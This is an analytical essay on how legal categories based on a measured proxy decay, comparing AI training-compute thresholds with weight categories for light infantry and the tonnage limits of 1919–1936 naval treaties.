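# Do legal categories based on equipment weight decay, and what does that mean for compute thresholds in AI law?

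## Measurable stand-ins in law and the ways they decay

Laws and treaties often regulate things by a measured quantity, applying extra duties or a ban to whatever falls on one side of a set figure. Speed limits and minimum ages work this way, as did several twentieth-century arms-control treaties that classified ships, tanks and aircraft by weight. Since 2023, governments have begun to classify artificial intelligence (AI) models by the amount of computation used to train them. Weapons kept changing after diplomats set the weight limits, and AI methods are changing now, which raises the questions of whether the weight limits kept their meaning and whether the computation limits will.

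In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers agreed to build no warship over 10,000 tons except capital ships (battleships and their like) and aircraft carriers, which made 10,000 tons the ceiling for a cruiser, the mid-sized warship of the day. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, the US government required companies to notify it when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The diplomats used tonnage as a stand-in for naval fighting power and the expense of competing in it. The officials used the number of operations to identify models capable enough to help with, say, a cyberattack.

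The measured quantity, such as tons or operations, is a stand-in for what the drafters want to control, which is the target. The AI literature usually calls the stand-in a proxy. The cutoff, or threshold, is the number at which the rule starts or stops applying. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, notes that American law has many such cutoffs. For example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and a business with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue is exempt from some record-keeping duties. A category decays as it becomes less able to pick out its target.

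### What training is and what a FLOP counts

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training exposes the model to a great deal of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, mostly on numbers with a decimal point, and one step of that arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, so it is a count, like miles, rather than a speed, like miles per hour. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

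This count is only indirectly related to danger. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that connect training compute with loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect. Some abilities seem to jump while loss falls smoothly, and the harm a capable model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can cope. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is a more indirect one. Tonnage is also an indirect measure. It limits how much armour, machinery and gunnery a ship can carry, which affects how well the ship fights, which affects who wins a war, but other factors can matter a good deal at each step.

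### Why lawmakers accept an imperfect number

Any such number is both over-inclusive, catching cases the drafters did not mean to catch, and under-inclusive, missing cases they did mean to catch. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) illustrates both problems with the minimum driving age. Lawmakers want responsible drivers on the road, and they set the age at sixteen knowing that this will exclude some careful fifteen-year-olds and admit some reckless adults.

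On Schauer's account, a generalisation is a rule when it is entrenched, meaning that officials follow it even where it doesn't serve its purpose. A legal cutoff therefore gets some cases wrong by design. A police officer who may ticket only drivers above fifty-five miles per hour has no say over which speeds are dangerous, while one told simply to ensure safe driving has a great deal. Without entrenchment, the number would be a rule of thumb, which officials drop whenever another decision would serve its purpose better.

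Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains in economic terms what lawmakers gain by accepting those errors. He defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", as one whose content is set afterwards, when a court judges what somebody did. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers must decide in advance what it requires, but a standard takes more work to follow and apply, because every driver and every judge must decide that afresh. A rule is therefore more likely to save work overall when similar cases come up often.

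For AI, that reasoning supports both case-by-case judgment and a numerical threshold. Few developers can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 would cost about $70 million for the computing alone, so a regulator could judge those models individually. But someone must first pick them out of the many models trained each year, and few methods would do that better than a number that is easy to measure. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design, whereas tests for dangerous abilities have to wait until the model exists. Naval architects likewise knew a ship's intended displacement at the design stage, long before anyone could tell how it would perform in battle.

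Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. A single cutoff is therefore rough because it is simple, and lawmakers could write a finer rule with several measurements, though it would be somewhat less clear.

They could also rely less on the rough number. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve mainly as an initial filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, with most decisions about safety measures left to closer tests. Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. This seems right, but the closer tests correct only one kind of error, since they clear harmless models that the filter catches, after some paperwork, but are never applied to dangerous models that it misses.

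Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog to a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a smaller assertion of power than stretching the sign to cover bears and pigs. He warns that this impression depends on a particular view of which official errors are worse. Still, a company whose model falls below a statutory number would have a strong case that the statute does not apply to it. Once a cutoff starts to miss cases it should cover, officials can do little about them unless someone changes the number or the law already provides another way to cover them.

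### Four kinds of decay

Some misfit exists on the day a rule takes effect, and the drafters usually accept it knowingly. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of the legal problems that follow technological change, Bennett Moses (2007) argues that later misfit is qualitatively different because new technology upsets the balance the drafters struck. Her running example is a ban on vehicles in a park. Even a ban drafted without mistakes would become over-inclusive if somebody invented a car that made no noise or pollution and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. It might also fail to cover a newly invented, noisy craft that flew over the park.

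Precise wording does not slow this decay and may speed it up. Brownsword (2019) argues in *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors* that people reasonably expect a law with penalties to be clear and exact, but the more accurately legislators describe a current technology, the sooner their description becomes outdated.

A numerical limit may also decay, even though it names no product. In Bennett Moses's example, a law that requires all cars to stop within a set distance is fair to every existing type of brake, but it mishandles a future car that brakes badly and protects people in some other way. A count of operations is likewise neutral only among the training methods that its drafters knew.

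Decay of this sort has at least four forms, and they call for different repairs.

Drift happens because technology changes the relation between a stand-in and its target, without anyone aiming to affect how the rule applies. An engineer designs a lighter boiler, or a programmer finds a training method that wastes fewer operations, and each would have done so without the law. A category's decay counts as drift if it would have happened even if no maker had known about the cutoff.

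Designing to the line occurs when makers shape their products to fall on the favourable side of a legal cutoff. Bennett Moses contrasts the creators of railways and the internet, who had purposes other than evading law, with the discoverer of a tax loophole, who is "deliberately trying to make the relevant tax provisions under-inclusive". The test is whether makers would build something different if lawmakers repealed the cutoff. Motives are hard to observe, but many products just under the cutoff are a good sign that makers are designing to it.

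Heim and Koessler rely on the same contrast when they argue that compute is difficult to circumvent. With a given set of algorithms, a developer who cuts operations also cuts the capability that worried the regulator. Better algorithms do reduce the operations needed, but Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress. Their argument works well for a developer who trains one model from scratch, but less well where capability can come from other sources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and to inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. Both can give a model more capability than its own training compute would suggest.

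Drift and design are also hard to separate in practice. A naval architect who is close to a tonnage limit has a strong reason to look for lighter machinery, so a cutoff can speed up the drift that undermines it.

When a rule's target disappears, the measurement still works but no longer serves a purpose. Bennett Moses recounts how some American states wanted to keep the range open for cattle, so they let landowners claim for damage by stray animals only if they had put up a proper fence. Barbed wire then made it cheap to fence large tracts, and the statutes no longer kept the range open, though officials could still tell a lawful fence from an unlawful one as easily as before. The test for such a rule is whether the thing its drafters worried about still exists or still matters. For AI, the target might disappear if defenders repaired software so thoroughly that a model's skill at finding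 flaws was no longer a threat.

A label can also survive with a new meaning. Before in vitro fertilisation, as Bennett Moses observes, the woman who supplied the egg and the woman who gave birth were the same person, so "mother" was a clear word in a custody rule. Afterwards they could be two people, but the word stayed in use. "Frontier model" could change in a similar way. It ordinarily means a model among the most capable of its time, but some laws define it by a fixed compute cutoff, and a model could still meet that definition long after better ones had overtaken it. This kind of decay can be tested by asking whether the people who wrote the word into law would recognise what it now covers.

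### A simple model of drift

Of the four, drift is the easiest to put into algebra. Let m be the measured quantity, tons or operations. Let a(t) be efficiency at time t, meaning how much capability a maker gets from each unit of m; for AI models this is algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that capability depends on the two multiplied together:

capability = a(t) × m

Lawmakers now fix a cutoff, m∗. A product exactly at the line has capability a(t) × m∗. Since a(t) grows, the line stands for a higher and higher level of capability, though nobody has touched the text. To keep the level where it was at the start, lawmakers need a(t) × m∗(t) to equal a(0) × m∗(0), and therefore

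m∗(t) = m∗(0) × a(0) / a(t)

To keep covering the same capability, a compute threshold has to fall by the same factor by which efficiency rises. If efficiency doubled every year, a cutoff of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 5 × 10^25 after one year and to about 3 × 10^24 after five. If lawmakers left it at 10^26, a developer could by then match the capability lawmakers originally had in mind with one thirty-second of the operations, and the rule would miss every such model trained with fewer than 10^26.

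This holds for any measure of capability that rises with a(t) × m, even if not proportionally, because keeping the measure constant means keeping the product constant. Researchers call the product effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. The formula fixes a cutoff in effective compute and converts it into raw operations each year. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than the raw count but much harder to measure, which is the same problem that led lawmakers to use a stand-in.

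The model is crude in other ways. It assumes that all makers are equally efficient at a given moment, though the best laboratory may be well ahead of its imitators. It also assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale and on every task. It leaves out work that developers do after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this work can raise capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Two AI models with the same m can therefore differ greatly in capability. For ships, a(t) is even less precise, because speed, armour and guns compete for the same tons and no single figure sums them up. The formula indicates which way a cutoff should move, but only roughly how far.

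### A fixed danger and the leading few

Even whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the rule's purpose. The formula suits a rule aimed at a fixed danger, such as the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen. Harm begins at the same level of capability whoever reaches it, so the threshold has to fall as efficiency grows and less compute is needed to reach that level.

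Other rules aim at the leading few, perhaps because the most capable models are the likeliest to bring surprises, or because only the richest firms can carry the burden of compliance. A cutoff of this kind has to follow the leaders. If M(t) is the training compute of the largest current run and k is some fixed fraction, then

m∗(t) = k × M(t)

and the number rises whenever M(t) does. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, on data that ran to the end of 2023. At that pace, a leading-few cutoff that started at 10^26 would have to stand at 6.4 × 10^27 after three years. A fixed-danger cutoff with the same starting point, and with efficiency doubling yearly as before, would have to stand at 1.25 × 10^25. The two corrections differ by a factor of about 500. Nothing guarantees that M(t) keeps growing, of course. If the leaders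 stopped enlarging their runs, the leading-few cutoff could stay put, and if they began to lead with smaller runs it would have to fall as well.

Heim and Koessler give further reasons for moving a cutoff, several of which would raise it. The operations that machine learning chips deliver per dollar had been doubling about every 2.1 years, so a fixed cutoff gradually covers smaller and poorer developers. Experience may show that models just above the cutoff are harmless. Society may also get better at withstanding attacks, so that serious harm begins at a higher level of capability. If D(t) is that level, the right cutoff is D(t) / a(t), which rises if defences improve faster than algorithms do. Treating the danger as fixed is therefore a simplification, though probably a fair one over a few years.

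Regulators therefore need to know which target a cutoff serves before they update it. If they mistake one target for the other, they will move the number in the wrong direction. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start from the rule's purpose when choosing what to measure, and to keep the power to replace the metric as well as change the figure.

### The argument from weapons to AI

The argument by analogy runs as follows.

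1. Arms treaties with weight limits and AI laws with compute cutoffs both use a measurable stand-in for a target that officials cannot cheaply measure.
2. In the military cases, engineers got more fighting power out of each ton, and makers designed to the line.
3. For those reasons, fixed weight limits lost much of their power to pick out their targets.
4. In AI, developers are getting more capability out of each operation, and they have some ways to put capability below the line.
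5. No difference between weapons and AI models prevents the same causes from having the same effect.
6. Therefore fixed compute cutoffs will lose much of their power to pick out their targets, unless lawmakers revise them.

Even people who favour compute cutoffs agree that developers are getting more from each operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends cutoffs as a practical proxy for risk, but concedes that new model designs and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. People disagree about how much this matters. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that her critique lacks nuance about what such thresholds can do, and they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.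 Gradual change can still add up, since doubling every year would leave a cutoff off by a factor of about a thousand in ten years. But a filter that works for three years, and that a regulator can then reset, may be well worth having, and nothing in the six steps rules that out.

The premise easiest to challenge is that no difference between weapons and AI undermines the analogy. A cruiser takes years to build and then stays the same size, whereas a developer can copy a model in minutes, alter it after training and run it for longer on a hard question. Some of these differences would make compute cutoffs decay faster than tonnage limits did, so they weaken the analogy but not its conclusion.

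Old treaties offer some evidence of how hard makers push against a limit once it exists and whether governments revise their numbers in time. The algebra predicts drift without this history, but it doesn't answer either of those questions, and AI law is too young to provide similar evidence.

Armies sorted infantry into light and heavy long before the arms treaties of the twentieth century, but these were mostly categories of military organisation. Commanders used them to describe how a unit was equipped and to decide what to use it for, and they could give light infantry heavier weapons without breaking a treaty. Weight became a legal line only when treaties set a figure and an agreed way of measuring it. The infantry labels can therefore show how a weight word drifts or takes on a new meaning, but not how people design equipment around a cutoff, because the labels had none.

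## Light and heavy infantry

In the Greek city-states of the fifth century BC, a hoplite was a foot soldier with a large round shield and a thrusting spear who fought shoulder to shoulder in a dense block called a phalanx. A peltast carried javelins and a smaller shield, the *pelte*, and fought in open order, with enough space to run forward, throw and retreat. Historians call hoplites heavy infantry and peltasts light infantry. At this stage a soldier's equipment was a fair guide to how he fought, since a man in full armour ran slowly and a man with a small shield weakened a phalanx.

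Equipment weight was never an exact guide to whether infantry were light or heavy. Richer hoplites wore a bronze breastplate or a corselet of stiffened linen and poorer ones wore little armour or none, but all fought in the same phalanx. By a common account, hoplite equipment then became lighter over time while peltast equipment became heavier. The evidence is better for the change in hoplite equipment. According to *The History of the Soldier's Load*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, the army of Philip II of Macedon replaced the most expensive parts of hoplite armour with cheaper materials in the fourth century BC, or did without them. Philip's men could spare the breastplate because their sarissa, a long pike weighing 5.5 to 7.5 kilograms, served for defence as well as attack. They wore less armour than a well-off hoplite but still fought in a phalanx, and historians still class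 them as heavy infantry.

Greek names for soldiers sometimes followed their equipment. The ancient historian Diodorus says the Athenian general Iphicrates gave hoplites a smaller shield and a longer spear, and that people then called these men peltasts, after the shield. Modern historians disagree about how far this reform went, but if Diodorus is right, a change of equipment could move a soldier from one category to another.

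The Roman Republic also sent skirmishers, the velites, ahead of its main infantry, which stood in three lines. The young men in the first line bought whatever armour they could afford, so by weight alone some of them might have counted as light. Around 100 BC the Romans replaced the three lines with a single type of heavy infantryman, the legionary. The general Gaius Marius also cut the baggage train to one mule for every fifty soldiers, so the men carried most of their own supplies and became known as Marius's mules. Marius wanted an army that was easier to supply, and the extra weight had little to do with how a legionary fought.

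### After armour

Firearms gradually made body armour less useful. English pikemen in the civil war of the 1640s still wore about 11 kilograms of it and carried at least 29.5 kilograms in all. By the start of the eighteenth century, muskets with bayonets had replaced the pike, and most infantry had stopped wearing armour. Giving up armour did not make soldiers' loads much lighter. British redcoats carried around 36.5 kilograms during the American War of Independence, according to *The History of the Soldier's Load*. People now called the men who fought in close ranks "line infantry", after their formation.

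Light infantry came back into European armies at about the same time. McMichael (1987), in *A Historical Perspective on Light Infantry*, a study for the US Army, lists the French chasseurs, the Prussian Jäger and the Austrian Grenz regiments, which skirmished, raided, laid ambushes and guarded the main force. Many ordinary regiments also had their own light company. Officers chose smaller, more agile men who shot well and could act without waiting for orders, and trained them to fight spread out. Light companies signalled by bugle, partly because a drum is hard to carry while running.

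These light infantry carried much the same kit as line infantry. Some had a lighter musket and others had rifles, but neither could change the total weight much. In one Wisconsin regiment in the American Civil War, each soldier carried about 27.5 kilograms, of which the musket made up about 4.5, or roughly a sixth. A company's training was a better indication of whether it was light infantry than the weight of its kit.

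In the nineteenth century this difference in training began to disappear too. France turned its 25 remaining light regiments into line regiments in 1854, because the two kinds had become so similar. Better weapons then made close ranks too dangerous for anyone. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Innovate Adapt and Win*, regular infantry had to adopt the looser style of light infantry because of the machine gun and the breech-loading rifle, which a soldier can reload quickly and lying down. In 1914 the British Army still had seven regiments with "light infantry" in their names. They differed from the rest in their bugle-horn badges, green full-dress helmets and faster parade march.

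The names lasted much longer. In *Discussions on Training and Employing Light Infantry*, McMichael reports that Neville Pughe, a British colonel, told him in July 1984 that the title of the army's Light Division was "something of a misnomer". Its battalions changed roles every three or four years like other British infantry, so a light infantry battalion could spend one tour on foot and the next in armoured vehicles in Germany. Pughe regarded them as ordinary infantry. In the British Army, he would give the name light infantry only to the Parachute Regiment and possibly the Gurkhas, because of how they trained and thought.

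### Soldiers' loads compared

*The History of the Soldier's Load* collects estimates from the Assyrians to the war in Afghanistan. The figures most useful here are these:

| Soldiers | What the figure covers | Load in kg | Share of body weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek hoplite | Armour, shield and weapons | 22.5–32 | 33–47% |
| Roman legionary | Full load, including supplies | About 36.5 | About 55% |
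| British infantry, Waterloo, 1815 | Load at the battle | 27.5–32 | Not given |
| British infantry and marines, Falklands, 1982 | Fighting order | 32–36.5 | Not given |
| 45 Commando, Royal Marines, Falklands, 1982 | Long march | 54.5–66 | Not given |
| US 82nd Airborne Division, Afghanistan | Fighting load | 29 | 36% |
| US 82nd Airborne Division, Afghanistan | Approach march | 43.5 | 55% |

Modern light infantry can carry more than ancient heavy infantry, clearly so on the march and by a small margin, if any, in battle. The marines of 45 Commando, who were light infantry by anyone's definition, crossed 129 kilometres of bog and loose rock in three days, carrying at least half as much again as a legionary on the march. Their load was also about twice a hoplite's, but the hoplite figure covers only what he wore in battle. On the march, slaves carried his food and bedding, and sometimes his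 shield. In battle, the British in the Falklands carried slightly more than a hoplite, and the American paratroopers carried about the same. Relative to body weight, even the difference on the march can disappear, since the paratroopers' approach load and the legionary's load both come to 55 per cent.

The article lists several problems with such numbers. Most are averages, which hide the fact that machine gunners and radio operators usually carry far more than riflemen. They are also dry weights, and a 3.2-kilogram British greatcoat of the First World War could soak up another 9 kilograms of water. Estimates of the legionary's load range from about 22.5 to 45.5 kilograms, and one writer thinks a legionary could fight all day under only 15. Given this uncertainty, a difference of four or five kilograms between armies doesn't support strong conclusions.

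Loads vary widely within light infantry, which is a stronger reason to doubt that weight defines the category. McMichael treats the Chinese army in the Korean War as a light infantry army, and its soldiers usually carried around 18.5 kilograms, about a third of what the marines carried in the Falklands. Both forces moved on foot through hills, attacked at night and depended little on roads, and they differed mainly in how much they carried.

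When soldiers stop carrying some items, others also tend to take their place. When an Australian battalion in Vietnam switched from reconnaissance to pacification, the contents of its packs changed but the total weight stayed the same. *Light Infantry?*, another article in the *Australian Army Journal*, attributes heavy loads to the supply system. A rifle company has only two soldiers to bring up its supplies, so commanders make everyone carry three days' food and ammunition in case nothing arrives. Standard packing lists also grow until they cover nearly everything the army issues. The article concludes that "light infantry" has almost become a contradiction in terms, because the soldiers who carry only what they need to fight are the mechanised infantry, whose vehicles hold the rest. Pughe made a similar point more cheerfully, saying that light troops must be able to carry heavy loads over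 difficult ground because they depend on their feet.

### Light as a shortage of vehicles

Today a "light" unit is usually one with few or no armoured vehicles and little heavy equipment, which makes it easy to move by air but weak in open country. The American light infantry divisions of the 1980s are the clearest example.

The US Army at the time had mostly heavy divisions, built to stop Soviet tanks in Germany, and too few ships and aircraft to move them elsewhere quickly. *The Strategic Utility of the United States Army Light Infantry* (Reece, 1998) describes how planners designed a smaller division. A 1981 design had 16,000 soldiers and needed 1,250 flights by large transport aircraft. In 1983 General John Wickham, the new chief of staff, asked for a division of 10,000 that would need only 400 to 500 flights and could support itself for 48 hours. The final design had just under 11,000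 soldiers. To reach that size, the planners removed much of the artillery support, the anti-tank weapons and the supply units, expecting a higher headquarters to lend them when needed.

Senior commanders in Korea and Europe asked what they would do with the light divisions, and other critics said the Army had never built up the higher-level support that the design assumed. Kellogg (1987), in *On Light Infantry*, defended the divisions as a way to balance an army with too many heavy units and to give the president more options. The title of Caldwell (1987), *Not Light Enough to Get There, Not Heavy Enough to Win*, states the opposite view.

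Weight was a good measure of how fast a division could reach the other side of the world. That speed depends on how many aircraft the division fills, which depends directly on the weight and bulk of its equipment. The weight of a soldier's pack, by contrast, had always been poor evidence of whether he could skirmish.

McMichael observed that light forces tend to grow heavier the longer they stay in a theatre of war. In the Second World War, the First Special Service Force, an American and Canadian mountain unit, acquired its own artillery battalion, and the 10th Mountain Division collected heavy machine guns and both American and captured German vehicles. In *The Queen of Battle*, an article in the US Army journal *Military Review*, the serving officers Anderson, Ducote and colleagues (2024) argue that none of five American infantry divisions with a light tradition, among them the 10th Mountain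 and the 82nd Airborne, is truly light any more. Two decades of fighting insurgents after 2001 left the units with armoured vehicles, trailers and bulky command posts. Moving a battalion's vehicles came to take about a third of its soldiers, and some soldiers carried more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms). These officers want the Army to rebuild light infantry, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problem, but other officers could check the share of soldiers needed to move vehicles.

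Commanders wanted protection from roadside bombs and better communications, and each addition made sense on its own. Nobody was trying to change the category. The 1980s measure, the number of aircraft needed to move a division, would still have shown the added weight, but the units kept their name as their equipment changed.

In the early 2000s the Army had meanwhile begun to form what people called medium-weight brigades around the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle much lighter than a tank. It hoped these brigades would arrive sooner than tank units and survive better than infantry on foot. The terms light, medium and heavy now ranked brigades by the vehicles they brought.

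The vehicles have kept changing. In February 2024 the Army announced a reduction in motorised infantry formations, though Anderson and colleagues complain that trucks and trailers still crowded the motor pools afterwards. According to the U.S. Army's *Organizing Light Cavalry in the Army of 2030*, the same announcement ended the cavalry squadrons, which scout ahead, in Stryker and infantry brigades based in the United States. The plans would leave each brigade a much smaller cavalry troop, and they treat light, airborne, air assault and armoured divisions as separate types. Since 2024 the Army has also been turning infantry brigades into "mobile" brigades, whose soldiers ride in small unarmoured trucks. These brigades are fairly easy to fly overseas, but they no longer move mostly on foot.

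The older idea is still used alongside the new one. Small Wars Journal's *Where Does Light Infantry Fit in the Indo-Pacific?* (2026) summarises an article in which Major Zackery Spear draws on Guadalcanal, Inchon and the Falklands to argue that the light infantry battalion has abilities an army would need in the Indo-Pacific. In Britain, Ares & Athena's *Might is Light* describes growing interest in light alternatives to armour since the war in Ukraine. Here "light" is again mainly a contrast with tanks.

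### Did the category decay?

One answer is that the category never decayed, because light infantry always named a role and weight was only a rough sign of it. McMichael makes the fullest case for this. He describes two camps in the American debate of the 1980s. One held that infantry is light because it has no heavy equipment. The other, mostly European, held that light infantry is "first of all, a state of mind", with organisation second. After studying four forces from the Second World War, Korea, Malaya and Borneo, he sided with the second camp. He found that the forces shared self-reliance, skill in using difficult ground, versatility and high morale, which produced a style of fighting based on surprise, night movement and small units.

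McMichael's best evidence is about units whose weight did not match their role. German mountain divisions in the Second World War were larger than the standard infantry division but fought as light infantry. British commando units of the 1980s had enough vehicles to carry everyone, but left behind what they did not need. He also points out that large parts of the American manual for light divisions repeated the manual for armoured and mechanised divisions word for word, so the Army had designed a light organisation without giving it a distinct way to fight. Morische (2018), in *Whither the Light Infantry?*, a Canadian staff college paper, likewise insists that light infantry is more than infantry without vehicles.

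This reading fits the period from the Greeks to Napoleon well. Hoplites belonged to one category whether or not they wore breastplates, and light companies did a different job from the line infantry even though their kit was similar. The story about Iphicrates doesn't fit, but a single disputed reform is weak evidence against the other cases.

It fits the last 150 years less well. Once all infantry fought in open order, the ability to skirmish no longer separated one regiment from another, and the British regiments that kept the name had no special role. McMichael can reply that a distinct style survived in the paratroopers and commandos, but he chose his four forces because he already considered them light, so it is not very surprising that they had much in common. Some of the traits he found, such as high morale and good junior leaders, are ones any army wants in any infantry. Many American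 planners also plainly meant airlift and equipment when they said "light". Even if they were mistaken about the true nature of light infantry, the word has changed its meaning if enough people in charge of divisions have used it that way for forty years.

At least two of the kinds of decay described earlier occurred. The target disappeared in the nineteenth century, when it stopped mattering which troops could fight in open order. The label survived with a new meaning, referring first to badges and marching pace and later to vehicles and airlift. Drift is harder to establish. Armour, pikes and packs changed for reasons unrelated to the categories, but weight had been such a poor sign of role from the start that there was little accuracy to lose. Drift is clearer in the American divisions after 2001, which kept their name as their equipment grew heavier.

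The closest example of designing to fit a threshold was the planners' response to Wickham's figure of 10,000 soldiers. They nearly met it by moving guns and supply units to another headquarters, so the division looked smaller on paper than the force it would need in a long campaign. They were following a specification and had no rule to escape, so their case shows only that people can meet a limit on one unit by putting part of its capability somewhere else.

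Infantry is therefore weak evidence that weight categories decay, because armies seldom used weight to decide which troops were light. A general knew which of his battalions could skirmish, or could ask their officers, and the category could survive almost any change in equipment as long as he judged the role directly. But a government that wants to limit a rival's forces cannot inspect a state of mind, so it has to count or weigh something.

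## Warship limits by tonnage and gun size, 1919 to 1936

After the First World War, the victorious governments chose to limit warships by weight. Naval architects call a ship's weight its displacement, because a floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water. Four treaties between 1919 and 1936 set limits on displacement.

### Germany's 10,000-ton armoured ships

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 left Germany with six old battleships and let it replace each one after twenty years. Article 190 limited a replacement "armoured ship" to 10,000 tons. The article gave no method for measuring displacement and set no limit on guns, though an Allied commission had some power over them. Most British battleships displaced 25,000 tons or more, so the Allies expected Germany to build small coast-defence ships like those of the Scandinavian navies.

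German designers considered a slow, heavily armoured ship with four 15-inch guns and a fast cruiser with 8-inch guns. The *Deutschland*, which entered service in 1933, fell between the two. It had six 11-inch guns, far larger than those of other modern cruisers, and a speed of 26 knots, which few battleships could match. Germany built two more, the *Admiral Scheer* and the *Admiral Graf Spee*, and the British called all three "pocket battleships".

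The designers saved weight elsewhere to make room for those guns. Shipyards normally riveted hull plates together, but the German yards welded more than 90 per cent of the hull, which cut its weight by about 15 per cent. Diesel engines also saved weight and gave the *Deutschland* a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. Its side armour was at most 80 millimetres thick, compared with about 330 millimetres on many British battleships.

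The ships were also too heavy. Germany declared all three at 10,000 tons, but they displaced 10,600, 11,550 and 12,340 tons. The *Graf Spee*'s excess was 19 per cent of its actual displacement, more than welding could have saved on the hull.

*Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, in the State Department Office of the Historian's edition of the treaty, says that welding and other weight savings gave the ships striking power comparable to a battleship's. This seems to overstate their power, since in December 1939 three British cruisers, none with a gun larger than 8 inches, damaged the *Graf Spee* enough to drive it into harbour at Montevideo. Two months later the German navy reclassified the two surviving ships as heavy cruisers.

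The 10,000-ton limit stopped Germany from building a full-sized battleship while it observed the treaty. But the Allies had expected a coastal navy, and Germany built ships that could attack merchant shipping in the South Atlantic. A tonnage limit restricts the total weight of guns, armour, engines and stores, but lets designers choose the mix.

On paper the ships complied, so the Allies had no legal grounds to stop them. Germany offered to halt the first one if the other powers admitted it to the Washington Treaty with 125,000 tons of battleships. Britain and the United States favoured concessions, but France refused. In 1932 France began a 26,500-ton battleship, the *Dunkerque*, largely in response to the German ships.

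### The Washington limits

The five powers that signed the Washington Treaty in 1922 agreed that no capital ship would exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. They also limited the total tonnage of each power's capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had their own limits, and other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun above 8 inches.

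The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) defined a new ship as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches in calibre. A navy therefore could not escape the rules for capital ships by putting very large guns on a small hull. The *Deutschland* would have counted as a capital ship at any weight because of its guns, but Germany was not a party to the treaty.

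The negotiators also had to agree on how to weigh a ship. With full fuel tanks and stores, the *Deutschland* displaced 14,290 tons, about a third more than its official displacement would have been even if Germany had reported it honestly. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the obvious method was to count a fixed fraction of a ship's fuel and supplies, but the United States objected.

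The powers settled on "standard displacement", which meant the weight of the ship complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, food and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Excluding fuel suited the United States, whose fleet would have to cross the Pacific in a war with Japan, because its ships could carry fuel for the longer voyage without counting it against the limit. A ton was 2,240 pounds.

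The drafters expected ships to change. They required the United States to arrange a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". They also restricted the rebuilding of old battleships, allowing up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against aircraft and submarines but, with a few exceptions, no stronger side armour or larger guns.

### The cruiser ceiling becomes the usual size

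Ten thousand tons was large for a cruiser. Many British cruisers of the First World War displaced between 4,000 and 5,000 tons, and the few that came close to 10,000, the Hawkins class, had 7.5-inch guns. Yet within a few years all five navies had begun cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The publisher's summary of *Warships After London* (Pen and Sword), by the naval historian John Jordan, describes a competition in "treaty cruisers" built to the maximum.

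A navy that chose a smaller design risked meeting a 10,000-ton opponent. The Washington Treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so building a large one did not use up any allowance. The main restraint was money. In 1925 the US Navy's senior admiral, Edward Eberle, recommended 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Congress authorised eight but funded only two, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The powers failed to agree on cruiser limits at Geneva in 1927, partly because the British and Americans wanted different sizes and numbers.

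They succeeded in London in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reprinted on the naval weapons website NavWeaps, sets both a total tonnage and a maximum number of ships for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Dividing the tonnage by the number of ships shows how close the largest cruisers had come to the tonnage limit for a single ship.

| Power | Total tonnage | Maximum number | Average tons per ship |
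|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 18 | 10,000 |
| British Commonwealth | 146,800 | 15 | 9,787 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 12 | 9,033 |

Some older or smaller ships lowered the British and Japanese averages. The American figure assumes that every ship would use its full allowance. Designers could miss that target, and the first American treaty cruiser, the *Pensacola*, came out about 900 tons under its allowance because its designers were so anxious to save weight.

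### *Mogami* and *Brooklyn*

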